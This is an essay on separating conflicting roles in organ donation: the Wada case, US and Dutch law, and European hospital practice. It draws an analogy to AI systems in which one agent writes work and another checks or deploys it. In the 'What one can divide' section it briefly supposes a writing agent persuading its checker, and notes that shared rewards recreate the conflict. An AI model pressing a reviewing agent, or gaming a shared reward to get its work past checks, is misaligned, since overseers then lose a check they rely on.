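# Separating Conflicting Roles in Medicine and in AI Agent Systems

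## Conflicting roles and the idea of separating them

Most organs for transplant come from people who have died, and most of those donors die in intensive care, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs*. Surgeons can recover organs after perhaps fewer than one death in a hundred. When donation is possible, the doctor treating a dying patient may know that the patient's kidneys, liver, lungs and heart could keep several other people alive. The doctor's task is to save this patient if possible, but a long, failing attempt can damage the organs, which must be in good condition for transplant.

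An actor has a *conflict of roles* when doing one task well gives it a reason to do another worse. Medicine's main remedy is to give the tasks to different people. WHO, the United Nations health agency, advised in 2010 that a doctor who determines a donor's death should not be directly involved in removing or transplanting the organs, or be responsible for the intended recipient's care. Builders of AI systems now face a similar choice. They can have one AI program both do a piece of work and judge whether it is sound, or they can split these tasks between two programs.

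*Mapping and Handling Conflicts of Interest in Deceased Organ Donation* (Shaw, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts conflicts in organ donation with the textbook case of a researcher whom a drug company pays according to the results of a trial. Staff who care for a potential donor often gain nothing from the transplant, but their duties clash. The same doctor may decide that a patient is past saving and then raise donation with the family, who may wonder whether the doctor gave up too soon. Shaw and colleagues, several of whom work for transplant organisations, reject the idea that donation always competes with good care, because for a patient who wanted to donate it is part of good care. That is fair once everyone accepts that the patient cannot be saved, but the problem is who makes that judgement and what other considerations may influence it.

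This suspicion deters some people from registering as organ donors. In HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025), a US government survey, 16% of people asked why they had not signed up said they feared that doctors would not treat them in serious medical need. In a December 2022 YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 14% of people who had not registered thought that registered donors were less likely to get life-saving care, as did 7% of registered donors. These figures do not measure how doctors actually treat donors.

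### Why disclosure and good character may not be enough

Splitting a job between two people takes extra staff and time, and the usual proposal for avoiding this is to disclose the conflict of interest instead. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to limit the harm from such conflicts includes disclosure. For example, a doctor who also works for the donation programme could tell the family so and let them weigh the advice accordingly.

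Experiments give some reason to doubt that disclosing a conflict of interest protects the people being advised. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the adviser's conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice worse. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments in which advisers help other people estimate, say, the value of a jar of coins, and earn more when the estimate is too high. Advisers who have disclosed this may feel that they have given fair warning and can now pursue their own interests. They may also exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount the advice. Later experiments found that disclosure also puts pressure on the listener. Rejecting advice from someone who has just admitted a conflict looks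 like an accusation, so people feel pushed to follow the advice even though they trust it less.

Cain and Banker discuss experiments by Koch and Schmidt, and by Church and Kuang, in which disclosure did reduce bias once advisers had a reputation to protect or listeners could punish them. They object that the advisers in those studies knew the true value to within a narrow range, so bad advice was a plain lie and easy to catch. Cain ran the original experiments and so has a stake in this argument, but the objection looks right for intensive care. If treatment stops, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether another two days would have brought a recovery. Shaw and colleagues add that disclosure leaves a grieving family to judge how much the conflict matters and may create mistrust where there was none.

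Relying on good doctors, the other simple remedy, is not enough according to Cain and Banker, because conflicts of interest are dangerous mainly for people who mean well, and nearly everyone does. A doctor who is certain of the right course will usually take it. When the doctor is uncertain, the option that suits their other interest looks a little more plausible, even though they are honestly asking what would be best for the patient. *Ethical Issues in Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Determination of Death* (Georgiou, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 33 papers on donation after a sudden cardiac arrest, reports the same worry about ambulance journeys. Under some protocols, the crew stops trying to resuscitate the patient at the scene but continues chest compressions to preserve the organs, and a doctor declares death only at the hospital. The worry is that the quality of the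 compressions might slip "subconsciously" on the way.

A further difficulty in transplantation is that the competing interest is a good one. Kindness towards the people waiting for organs pushes a doctor in the same direction as greed would, and a compassionate doctor may feel that pressure more strongly.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A patient is on life support, and their organs, if usable, will save three people. If treatment stops now, the patient dies and the organs are usable with probability 0.9. If treatment continues, the patient recovers with probability *p*. Otherwise the patient dies after a longer decline, and the organs are usable with probability 0.5.

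An actor who wants to save as many lives as possible compares two averages. Stopping saves 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 lives. Continuing saves

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 − 0.5*p*.

At *p* = 0.4, continuing treatment saves an average of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.3 lives, so the actor stops treating a patient with a 40% chance of recovering. Continuing never saves more than 1.5 lives on average, so the actor stops whatever *p* is. Even at *p* = 1, when treatment is certain to work, continuing saves 1 life and stopping saves 2.7. Oddly, treatment also looks worse as the patient's chance of recovery rises, because a recovery saves one life but forgoes organs that would save 1.5 on average.

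Few doctors would reason like this, but even a weak tendency to do so is enough to favor stopping. Suppose a doctor counts the patient's life as 1 and each recipient's life as some fraction *w*. The calculation then favors stopping whenever *w* is greater than *p* / (1.2 + 1.5*p*).

| Chance of recovery if treated (*p*) | Average lives saved by continuing | Average lives saved by stopping | Doctor prefers to stop if *w* is above |
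|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 2.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.37 |

When a patient has one chance in ten (*p* = 0.1), even a doctor who gives each stranger only 8% of the patient's weight has reason to stop treatment. The doctor also has to estimate *p*, and one who rounds 0.1 down to zero reaches the same decision without weighing the patient against the strangers, and can sincerely report that the organs played no part in it.

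Separating the roles removes the organ term, the part of the sum that counts the recipients. A doctor responsible only for the patient compares *p*, the patient's chance if treatment continues, with zero, the chance if it stops, and continues for as long as *p* is worth the burden of treatment. The ethics committee of the French Intensive Care Society (2012) expressed the aim of separation as a question for staff to ask themselves: was their attention to the donor's vital interests free of any thought of retrieving organs?

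Separating the roles changes nothing else about the doctor, who has the same medical knowledge and temperament as before. A doctor who misreads the scans and puts *p* at zero will still stop treating a patient whose real chance was 0.4, and a callous doctor may stop because they are tired after a long night. At *p* = 0.4, the separation also gives up 1.4 lives on average, the difference between 2.7 and 1.3, and anyone who defends it has to explain why that loss is acceptable.

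### The transplant surgeon in moral philosophy

Part of the defence is based on trust. If patients believed that their doctors made this calculation, fewer would register as donors, and some might avoid hospitals altogether. Philosophers have looked for a reason that would hold even if nobody found out about the calculation.

The puzzle goes back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot thought that if one patient needs all of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of it each, we should let the one die and save the five. Foot then asked why we may not kill someone for "spare parts" that would save as many, and answered that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. A doctor giving out the drug only chooses whom to help, while someone who kills for spare parts injures one person to help others. Foot also considered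 refusing food to a beggar because researchers need bodies. This is only letting a person die, but because the death is the aim, Foot was inclined to count it as a breach of the stricter duty. A doctor who withdraws treatment to obtain organs is in much the same position. Foot remarked that such examples were not very fanciful, given the disputes of the time over mortally ill patients whose eyes or kidneys were to go to others.

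The surgeon appears in a 1976 paper by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who returned to the case in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Five patients will die today without transplants. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, but he declines when the surgeon asks for his organs. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon must not operate. They also all said that the driver of a runaway trolley may turn it away from five track workers and onto one, although in both cases one person would die and five would live.

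Thomson did not think that the difference between killing and letting die could explain this. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, and a bystander who does nothing only lets five die, yet Thomson held that the bystander may throw it. Another proposal is that the surgeon needs the young man, since the five patients could not live if he vanished, whereas the five on the track would still be saved if the side track were empty. Thomson challenged this proposal with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one worker stops the trolley. The rescue then does depend on that worker, but turning the trolley still seemed permissible to Thomson. In 2008 Thomson took the view that the distinction between killing and letting die may dissolve the problem after all. The philosopher Frances Kamm examines that view in a Tanner lecture and tries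 to revive the problem.

The verdict on the surgeon is therefore much more certain than any explanation of it. It applies only partly to intensive care, because the young man is healthy and refuses, while a patient there may be close to death and may have agreed to donate. But if the verdict is right, the fact that an act would save more lives does not by itself permit a doctor to do it, and a rule that stops doctors from deciding on that basis is not necessarily a mistake just because more people die under it on average.

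### What one can divide: authority, information and reward

Other institutions split tasks for similar reasons. Loewenstein and colleagues mention the regulations that separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms. Without that separation, an auditor would be checking the books of a client whose consulting fees the firm wanted to keep. *Separation of duties* is the general rule that no single actor may carry out all the steps of a sensitive action. If one clerk enters a payment and another must approve it, either clerk can steal the money only if the other is dishonest or careless.

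Applying the idea to AI requires a few more terms. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task, for instance by running commands or sending messages. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts and gives a task. An *orchestrator* is the agent or program that divides a task among subagents and collects their results. A model's *context* is the text available to it when it acts. Its *weights* are the learned numbers that make up the model, and copies of a model have the same weights. Two agents can therefore have the same weights but different contexts, as if one doctor sat in two rooms with different patient notes in each.

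Separating roles in a hospital or among AI agents involves dividing three things: what each actor may do (*authority*), what each may see (*information*) and what each is judged on (*reward*). For a doctor, the reward might be pay, promotion or standing with colleagues, while for an agent it is the score used to train it or the measure of success in its instructions.

Dividing authority is meant to prevent the act itself. A transplant surgeon may work through the example, arrive at 2.7 lives and wish that treatment would stop, but cannot act on that wish without authority over the ventilator. Similarly, a developer can let one agent write a change to a program and allow only another to deploy it. The surgeon may still try to persuade the doctor who controls the ventilator, and the first agent may try to persuade the second.

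Dividing information is meant to keep the considerations of one task from influencing judgements in the other. A doctor who does not know whether the patient is a registered donor, or whether anyone nearby is waiting for a liver, has no basis for weighing a possible donation when deciding on treatment. An agent that checks a piece of work can see the work without seeing its author's case for approving it. This separation is hard to maintain among people who work in the same building. Many of the papers in Georgiou and colleagues' review propose separate teams for treatment and donation, but some concede that the conflict remains if the teams are in contact. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (2011), which calls for a moratorium on this kind of donation, argues that the conflict is unavoidable even if staff never meet the particular recipient, because the same intensive care staff look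 after both dying patients and transplant patients.

Dividing reward is meant to remove the reason for wanting the wrong outcome. A hospital can let the treating doctor know everything about the waiting list and still ensure that nobody judges that doctor by the number of organs recovered. This does not help if the doctor cares about the recipients without being rewarded for it, in which case only a limit on information or authority will help. It is also a mistake to divide authority but not reward. If a hospital appoints separate teams but praises both for a rise in transplants, the treating doctor has as much reason to stop treatment early as before. The same problem arises when one AI agent writes code and another checks it, but both are rewarded only when the code goes into use.

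## The medical rules that keep care apart from transplantation

When surgeons began to transplant hearts, no law stated who should declare the donor dead. Brink and Hassoulas (2009), in *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*, describe how Christiaan Barnard dealt with this in Cape Town in December 1967. The donor, Denise Darvall, had a massive head injury from a road accident, and a neurosurgeon had certified that she had no chance of recovery. Barnard also invited the state's forensic pathologist into the operating room. Staff turned off the ventilator, Darvall's heart stopped, and Barnard's assistants opened her chest only after the pathologist had pronounced her dead. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, a 2026 review, adds that the pathologist waited through five minutes without electrical activity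 in the heart before pronouncing death.

This did little to separate care from transplantation, because the team had already prepared the donor for surgery and the recipient lay ready in the next room. But someone outside the team had watched the donor die and could say so afterwards.

Surgeons around the world performed 102 heart transplants in 1968, and rules followed quickly. On 30 July a national conference of US state law commissioners approved a model law on organ gifts. On 5 August a Harvard committee published criteria for diagnosing death from the loss of brain function. The World Medical Assembly, meeting in Sydney the same day, announced its own declaration, as *The Declaration of Sydney on human death* (2007) recounts. Under the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Sydney* (1968), two or more doctors should decide that a donor is dead, and they should "in no way be immediately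 concerned" with the transplant. *Time* reported that the Harvard committee also wanted those doctors kept off the transplant team. Sir Leonard Mallen, whom *Time* quoted, wanted the separation so that nobody could claim that doctors had murdered a donor to get an organ.

### The Wada case

On 8 August 1968, Juro Wada, a surgeon in Sapporo, performed Japan's first heart transplant. He took the heart of a 21-year-old student who had drowned and transplanted it into 18-year-old Nobuo Miyazaki, who died 83 days later. Brannigan (1992), in *A chronicle of organ transplant progress in Japan*, reports that members of the transplant team had also helped to declare the donor dead, and that they left no adequate record of the criteria they used.

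That December, six Chinese herbalists filed a complaint accusing Wada of murder. In September 1970 prosecutors decided not to indict him, for lack of evidence, according to NZPA-Reuter's *No Charge Of Murder*. There was no trial, although Brannigan writes that Wada was acquitted.

The most detailed case against Wada comes from an inquiry by Japan's bar federation, which Muraoka (村岡, 2019) summarises in *和田心臓移植事件50年*, a history written fifty years after the operation. The student had revived in the ambulance, and the doctor who first treated him found his vital signs close to normal. The local hospital then sent him 40 kilometres to Wada's university, where the heart surgeons took him over and kept anaesthetists and nurses away. According to the inquiry, they gave him an anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant, neither of which helps to revive a patient, and ten times the usual dose of a steroid,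 which made sense only as a precaution against rejection. They began cutting into his chest before his parents had agreed to anything. The team put the time of death at 2.05 in the morning, but a surviving heart tracing shows activity at 2.29.

Wada's team published a different account, in which they spent more than three hours trying to save the student, partly with a heart-lung machine, and failed. Muraoka, who believes that the operation unlawfully killed both patients, is not a neutral source, and no court tested the bar federation's findings. The dispute was hard to settle because a team might attach a heart-lung machine either to keep a patient alive or to keep a heart fresh, and the machine looks the same in either case. The parents saw their son connected to it and were grateful that the doctors were trying so hard. Wada told them that two people would die unless they let him save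 one, and they signed. A doctor responsible only for the student could have said what the machine was for, but the student had no such doctor, so nobody independent could confirm Wada's account even if it was true.

The recipient, Miyazaki, may have needed protection too. His previous physician found only one diseased heart valve and estimated that an artificial valve would have given him about ten more years of life. Wada's team diagnosed disease in several valves and judged that only a transplant would suffice. They withheld the removed heart from the pathologists for half a year, and the inquiry concluded that somebody had swapped one of its valves for another person's. Having an independent doctor declare the donor dead would not have protected Miyazaki, because the doubtful judgement was that he needed a transplant.

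Heart transplantation in Japan then stopped for about three decades. Kokubo's *Public Sphere for Brain Death and Transplantation in Japan* found no mention of heart transplants in a leading Japanese journal for heart surgeons from 1970 to 1983. From 1984, some patients went abroad for the operation. According to The Japan Times' *Obituary Juro Wada* (2011), doctors who took organs from brain-dead donors kept facing criminal complaints until a transplant law came into force in 1997. *Challenges in advanced heart failure care in Japan* reports that even in 2023 the country performed only 115 heart transplants.

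One team's double role does not explain all of this. Surgeons in most countries gave up heart transplants around 1970 because only 11% of the patients who had one between 1968 and 1970 lived for two years. Many Japanese people also rejected the idea that someone with a beating heart could be dead, and Brannigan could not tell whether critics objected mainly to this definition of death or to transplantation itself. Heart transplants resumed elsewhere once the drugs improved, but not in Japan. Japan's *Organ Transplantation Law* of 1997 requires at least two doctors to agree that a donor is brain-dead, and none of them may remove or transplant the organs.

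### The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act

The US commissioners approved their model law, the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, nine days before Wada operated. A model law takes effect only where a state enacts it, and 41 states had enacted this one by the spring of 1970. Under Section 7(b), the doctor who attends the donor at death determines the time of death. If there is no attending doctor, the doctor who certifies the death determines it. Whichever doctor does this "shall not participate in the procedures for removing or transplanting a part".

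The surgeon therefore has to wait for another doctor to certify the death. Luyties explains in *Suggested Revisions to Clarify the Uncertain Impact of Section 7* that this should deter surgeons from removing organs too early, because the other doctor might certify that the patient died afterwards. In the drafting debate, one commissioner said that a doctor holding both jobs "might jump the gun" and proposed keeping only the ban on doing both jobs, without any rule on who determines death. The conference refused because its drafters also wanted to let doctors decide when a person is dead. The drafters wrote in their official comment on the section that "no reasonable statutory definition is possible".

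Luyties found two weaknesses in the ban. First, the word "participate" might cover only the operation itself, or also testing the donor's tissue, moving the body and keeping the organs supplied with oxygen. Second, the ban keeps the doctor who determines death out of the transplant but does not stop the transplant surgeon from helping to determine death. A surgeon could help treat the donor, advise a colleague on whether the donor was dead and then operate, so long as the colleague made the official finding. Luyties proposed a clause forbidding surgeons who remove or transplant organs from taking part in determining death. Colorado, Missouri and Pennsylvania had already amended the ban, apparently because they thought it incomplete, while Iowa and South Carolina relaxed it for the removal of eyes.

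Section 4(d) made an exception by letting donors name, in a will or on a donor card, the surgeon who would carry out the removal, "notwithstanding Section 7(b)". Donors could therefore choose their own doctor, even if that doctor would also determine their death. The exception has some appeal because the ban protects the donor, who might trust a family doctor more than a stranger. Its weakness, which disclosure shares, is that the person at risk must judge the conflict in advance. Someone who signs a card in good health cannot know what pressures the doctor will face years later, when another patient may be waiting.

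Some legislators worried more about section 7(c), which protected anyone who acted "in good faith" under the Act from lawsuits and prosecution. An Oregon legislator feared that it would excuse a doctor who was eager to get a transplant and careless about whether the donor was dead. The drafters replied that the clause did not cover negligence, but six states rewrote or removed it anyway. Separating the roles is less useful if the doctor who declares death can't be held accountable for mistakes.

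The commissioners revised the Act in 2006. The South Dakota Legislature's *Revised Anatomical Gift Act*, which enacts the revision, applies the ban to both the doctor who attends the patient at death and the doctor who determines the time of death. A surgeon who has been treating the dying patient can no longer avoid the ban by letting a colleague sign the certificate. The South Dakota text has no counterpart to section 4(d), but it still lacks Luyties's clause, so a surgeon who is consulted about the time of death, but neither determines it nor attends the patient, is arguably free to operate.

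### Why the rule needs a fixed moment of death

These laws assign one doctor to the time before death and others to the time after it. The division rests on the *dead donor rule*, under which doctors may take vital organs only from someone who is already dead, and taking them must not cause the death. *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation* derives the rule from the ban on killing. In practice, the rule also fixes when the surgeons may begin. Otherwise, the treating doctor and the surgeon would both have a claim on the same body, and even a hospital with two separate teams could not settle which of them should act.

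The Declaration of Sydney describes death as a gradual process in which different tissues fail at different rates, so there is no obvious biological moment of death. By the estimates Luyties gives, once oxygenated blood stops flowing, the outer layer of the brain is beyond saving within five minutes, the liver within 15, the heart within 30 and the kidneys within 45. The surgeon needs living organs from a dead donor, so there is constant pressure to draw the line between life and death as early as possible.

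The model law that US commissioners wrote in 1968 barred the doctor who determined death from taking part in the transplant, but declined to define death. Courts had treated a person as dead only when breathing and circulation stopped, so Luyties worried that a judge might find a surgeon who took a beating heart guilty of homicide, even if an independent doctor had fully followed the Harvard criteria. In 1981 a US presidential commission backed another model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, to fill this gap. Under that law, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

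A doctor who declares death independently of the transplant team still applies criteria that other people wrote, and those people can have conflicting roles too. The Harvard committee included Joseph Murray, the surgeon who had performed the first successful kidney transplant, and its report gave the difficulty of obtaining organs as one reason for revising the criteria. That does not make the criteria wrong, and doctors also needed to know when they could stop ventilating patients who would never recover.

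The meaning of "irreversible" is also disputed. *Death, organ transplantation and medical practice* (Huddle, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) describes the disagreement over donors whose hearts have stopped. Some critics argue that a patient is dead only when no effort could restore life. Resuscitation might still succeed a few minutes after the heart stops, so on this view surgeons are taking organs from living people. The Canadian intensive care doctor Sam Shemie replies that doctors treat patients as dead or not according to whether anyone intends to resuscitate them. This fits ordinary practice, since nobody tests whether a patient who has refused resuscitation could have been revived. But it makes the moment of death depend partly on a decision by staff, who must then make that decision without considering the organs. The dispute is sharper when surgeons restart circulation inside the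 donor's body.

### From treatment to recovery, step by step

Separating care from transplantation is hardest in donation after circulatory death, in which doctors declare a patient dead because circulation has stopped. Staff begin to plan the donation while the patient is alive, and the patient usually dies because they withdraw life support. In the United States, an *organ procurement organization* finds potential donors in its region, seeks consent and arranges the recovery of organs. Its staff therefore have contact with the patient and family before the death.

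The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, sets ethical standards for the profession. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national transplant system, has policies that bind hospitals and procurement organizations. The table combines these standards and policies with the 2006 Act and the WHO principle to list the rules for each step. It leaves out variations between hospitals.

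| Step | Who carries it out | Who must stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision to withdraw treatment | Treating doctors with the patient or family | All members of the transplant team (AMA). The procurement organization may not raise donation with the family until they have decided (US network) |
| 2. Consent to donation | Usually procurement staff, unless the patient has already registered | Staff who care for the dying patient should have a separate role from those who ask for the organs (AMA) |
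| 3. Withdrawal of treatment | The hospital's own team | Procurement and recovery staff may not direct or give end-of-life care (US network) |
| 4. Declaration of death | A hospital clinician with legal authority to declare death | Procurement and recovery staff (US network), and any doctor responsible for the intended recipient (WHO) |
| 5. Waiting period | The hospital's own team watches for any return of circulation | The recovery team may not begin |
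| 6. Recovery of organs | Visiting or transplant surgeons | The attending doctor and the doctor who determined the time of death (2006 Act) |

The waiting period exists because a stopped heart occasionally restarts by itself. It starts when circulation stops and commonly lasts two to five minutes. Some hospitals declare death at the beginning of the period and others at the end, but in both cases the surgeons must wait until it is over.

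The order of the first two steps matters as much as the names in the last column. If the family decides to stop treatment before anyone mentions organ donation, the prospect of donation cannot have influenced that decision. But this order protects the family's decision better than the doctor's. A doctor in intensive care knows that donation is possible and may already have referred the patient to the procurement organization, as US hospitals do when patients are near death. Hospitals also differ in how strictly they follow the order, and federal investigators have found serious breaches of it in Kentucky.

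The AMA opinion bars members of the transplant team from any role in the decision to withdraw treatment or in the pronouncement of death, but it says that those who care for the dying patient should stay out of organ recovery only "to the greatest extent possible". The 1968 Act was stricter with caregivers than with the transplant team, so a hospital that follows both closes most of the gap that Luyties complained about. The AMA's order of priority is sensible because a transplant surgeon who helps decide that a patient should die is a greater danger than a nurse who comforted the patient and later hands over instruments.

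In the Netherlands, article 14 of the Organ Donation Act requires a doctor to establish death before anyone removes an organ, and that doctor may not be involved in removing or implanting it. The WHO principle also excludes any doctor responsible for the intended recipient's care, who might have a strong reason to want the organ even without taking part in the surgery. The World Medical Association's 1968 text called for at least two independent doctors to establish death, while its later *Declaration of Sydney on the Determination of Death* refers to one.

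These rules control who does what, but they are less clear about what may be done to a living patient for the sake of the organs. Under the South Dakota act, once a hospital refers a dying patient, nobody may withdraw measures that keep the organs usable while the procurement organization examines the patient, unless the hospital or the organization knows that the patient objected. Another section keeps such measures in place even if the patient has signed a document refusing life support, unless that document expressly provides otherwise. The commissioners changed that part of their model in 2007, so that the attending doctor and the patient, or whoever speaks for the patient, together settle the conflict between the document and the measures. Dutch law allows preparatory measures before death only if they are compatible with the patient's treatment and cannot wait. A rule like South Dakota's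 lets the interests of transplantation shape the patient's care while the treating doctor is still formally in charge.

### Advocates for living donors

When a living person donates a kidney or part of a liver, the donor and recipient are patients at the same time, and often members of the same family. One team cannot hand over to another at the donor's death, as it can with a deceased donor. The operation also has no medical benefit for the donor. In these cases, hospitals appoint someone to look after the donor's interests.

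The HHS Advisory Committee on Organ Transplantation's *Summary Meeting Notes* (2002) record how US advisers worked out this role. After a liver donor died in New York State, a state committee considered a moratorium on such operations but rejected it because it would lead to more deaths. The committee instead proposed a donor advocate team at every centre. The team would have at least three members with expertise in transplantation, including a social worker and a physician, and at least one member would have no part in assessing the recipient. All the members would have to agree before a donation could proceed. The donor would then have two weeks to reconsider before signing, and the centre could still refuse.

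Suppose, for illustration, that each of three members has a 60% chance of noticing that a relative is pressuring the donor, and that they judge independently. If any one member can veto the donation, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Under a majority vote, at least two would have to notice, and the chance falls to 65%. But a veto also turns away more willing donors who are suitable. If each member wrongly objects to a suitable donor 10% of the time, a single veto blocks 27% of suitable donors, while a majority vote blocks about 3%. A veto makes sense if harming a healthy donor is much worse than losing a transplant, and less sense if the recipient will die without it. The members' judgments may not be independent, however. Three colleagues who share an office and a view of the case may make the same mistakes, in which case consulting all three adds little protection.

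A member of the public raised this point at the meeting and suggested that someone from outside the transplant system might speak up more readily. David Conti, who chaired the New York committee, answered that a person with a veto must understand transplantation, and that the team could not protect the donor without knowing about the recipient. His reply is fair, but anyone who knows enough to judge the operation is likely to work with the surgeons who want to perform it.

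A federal subcommittee at the same meeting accepted that advocates would be colleagues of the transplant staff and would know something about the recipient, but said they must know that their decisions will not affect their jobs at the centre. It also gave advocates less power than New York's committee did. A decision against donation would be final if the donor and the advocate both made it, but if the donor wanted to go ahead and the advocate disagreed, the advocate only had to explain why.

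US regulations have required an independent living donor advocate or advocate team since 2007. The advocate may not be routinely involved in transplantation and must make sure that the donor's decision is informed and free from coercion. The regulations do not include New York's single-member veto. An advocate can object, but it is difficult to protect donors by overruling them when they understand the risks and still want to donate.

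### Doctors who might inherit

An older medical rule leaves the conflicting tasks with one doctor but removes the reward. Article 909 of the French Civil Code bars doctors, pharmacists and other health workers who treated a person during a fatal illness from benefiting from gifts or bequests that the person made to them during that illness. Dutch civil law has a similar ban on bequests. The heirs do not have to prove that the doctor pressured the patient, which would be hard because the patient was the main witness and is dead.

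The French article has exceptions. A patient may leave a particular gift as payment for services, if it is reasonable given the patient's means and what the carer did. The article also exempts some carers who are relatives, since otherwise a doctor who nursed a dying parent could lose an inheritance.

A doctor barred from inheriting under France's article 909 may still treat the patient, know everything about the illness and declare the death. This works because the benefit would go to the doctor personally, and a court can cancel it without harming anyone else. The benefit of a transplant goes to the recipient, and could be cancelled only by wasting the organ. Article 909 also doesn't cover a will made before the patient fell ill, even though such a will gives the doctor a reason to hope for an early death.

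## How strictly hospitals separate the two roles in practice

The law keeps the doctor who declares death out of the transplant, but it mostly lets hospitals decide who raises donation with the family and when. European hospitals do this in quite different ways, partly because they worry about different kinds of conflict, real and perceived. A conflict is real if the prospect of obtaining organs gives a doctor a reason to treat the patient worse, even if nobody notices. It is perceived if the family or a colleague believes that the organs influenced the doctor, whether or not they did.

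*Contribution of the ethics committee of the French Intensive Care Society* concedes that families may always worry a little that staff are using the patient as a means to an end, but says staff must be absolutely convinced that they are not doing so.

### Sweden, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain

Sweden separates the roles least. Two doctors must make and document the decision that further treatment is futile. The intensive care doctor and nurse then raise donation with the family themselves, although some regions also involve a specialist donation nurse. Since the law changed in 2022, staff may also start treatment, such as putting a patient on a ventilator, purely to find out whether donation is possible. They may do so before anyone knows what the patient wanted, and may continue for up to 72 hours after the two doctors' decision. British guidance currently rules out starting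 treatment for this purpose. British hospitals do admit patients with devastating brain injuries to intensive care when donation is likely to follow, but they do so to establish the prognosis.

Dutch intensive care doctors also raise donation themselves, after they have judged treatment futile and looked the patient up in the national donor register. A coordinator comes to the hospital once there is consent. In a one-year pilot in 2022–23, doctors spoke to the coordinator earlier, before giving the family the bad news, and could invite the coordinator to join the conversation about donation. Few did, because both doctors and coordinators hesitated. The doctors who tried it liked it, partly because they could concentrate on the patient's care while the coordinator asked about donation.

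In the United Kingdom, two senior doctors must agree to withdraw treatment. The consultant, the senior doctor in charge, breaks the news to the family and hands over to a specialist nurse once they have accepted that the patient will die. These nurses work for NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. They are allowed to hear about a patient before the decision to withdraw treatment, which can spare the family a long wait, but they may not give medical care to a potential donor who is still alive. Introducing the nurse has been awkward. Guidance from 2013 suggests describing the nurse as a specialist colleague who helps to support families, without mentioning donation. This avoids bringing up donation too early, but a family that later works out why the nurse was there could reasonably feel misled.

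Separating the roles is harder in Spain, because the donor coordinator is often an intensive care doctor in the unit treating the patient. All the unit's senior intensivists meet with the other specialists who have treated the patient to decide whether to withdraw treatment. A coordinator who works in the unit takes no part in that decision, and another doctor leads the discussion. The coordinator may go on treating the patient, but raises donation with the family only after the family has agreed to stop treatment.

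| Country | Who decides that treatment is futile | Who raises donation | When the donation specialist enters | Conflict mainly addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Two doctors | The treating doctor and nurse | Varies by region | Real, through the second doctor |
| Netherlands | The treating doctors | The treating doctor and nurse | Usually after consent | Real, but mostly after consent |
| United Kingdom | Two senior doctors | A specialist nurse, after a handover | Sometimes before the decision, to advise staff | Perceived, through the handover |
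| Spain | All the unit's senior intensivists, with other specialists | The donor coordinator | Early, to assess suitability, but outside the decision | Both |

The Spanish arrangement removes the coordinator's authority over one decision but changes little else. The coordinator usually knows early on that the patient might donate, and the colleagues at the meeting know what the coordinator's job is. Because they work together every day, the coordinator can make a view known without voting. The abstention still reduces the conflict, since the one doctor whose job includes arranging donations no longer takes part in the decision. But it doesn't cover every patient. Spanish hospitals admit some people with fatal brain injuries to intensive care only to keep donation possible, and in those cases the coordinator asks the family about donation while the patient is alive.

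Some intensive care doctors in Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also hold paid posts in which they promote donation. British guidance classes such a post as managerial and identifies no specific conflict in it. That seems too lenient, because even if these doctors never coordinate a particular donation, part of their job is to see that donations happen, and they may also have to decide whether a possible donor's treatment is futile. Under the Spanish rule, a coordinator in that position would leave the decision to colleagues.

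### The argument for continuity of care

Swedish intensivists see no conflict in raising organ donation with a patient's family. They regard it as one of many conversations with people they have come to know, and they think handing it to someone else would be a "betrayal" of the family's trust. They also think a doctor who suddenly steps back when donation comes up may seem to have something to hide.

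The evidence for that last point, about how families react, is thin. *Physician Experiences with Communicating Organ Donation with the Relatives* (Witjes, Vorstius Kruijff and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,322 Dutch donation requests in which the family had to decide. Families consented in 39.7% of cases when the doctor who asked had already had contact with them during the hospital stay, and in 38.8% when the doctor had not. This comparison doesn't quite test a handover, but the difference would probably be bigger if an existing bond mattered a great deal to families' decisions.

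Families in Wales also seem to have got on well with a newcomer. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* drew on 88 accounts from family members, almost all of whom felt supported by the specialist nurses, whether or not they agreed to donation. Some relatives did not meet a nurse as planned, and their experience was worse until they did. The handover in Britain need not be sudden either, since the doctor and nurse often meet the family together.

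The Swedish argument from loyalty is harder to dismiss. Some families would rather be asked about donation by someone they know, and the treating doctor asks only after two doctors have decided that treatment is futile, so the answer cannot change that decision. But a doctor who expects to make the request may already be thinking about the organs when judging the prognosis, and a family that trusts the doctor will find it hard to notice if this has affected the judgment. Trust can also make it harder for the family to refuse.

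### What separation looks like on the ward

*Making organ donation after circulatory death routine* (Cooper and Murphy, 2024) draws on Cooper's interviews with 23 staff at two English hospitals, including 13 intensive care consultants and eight specialist nurses. Many of the consultants deliberately kept their distance from donation. One introduced the nurse to the family and then walked away. When a donor's relative suggested putting up posters about transplant recipients in the rooms where families wait, some intensive care staff grimaced, and one explained that they had tried hard to keep their work separate from donation.

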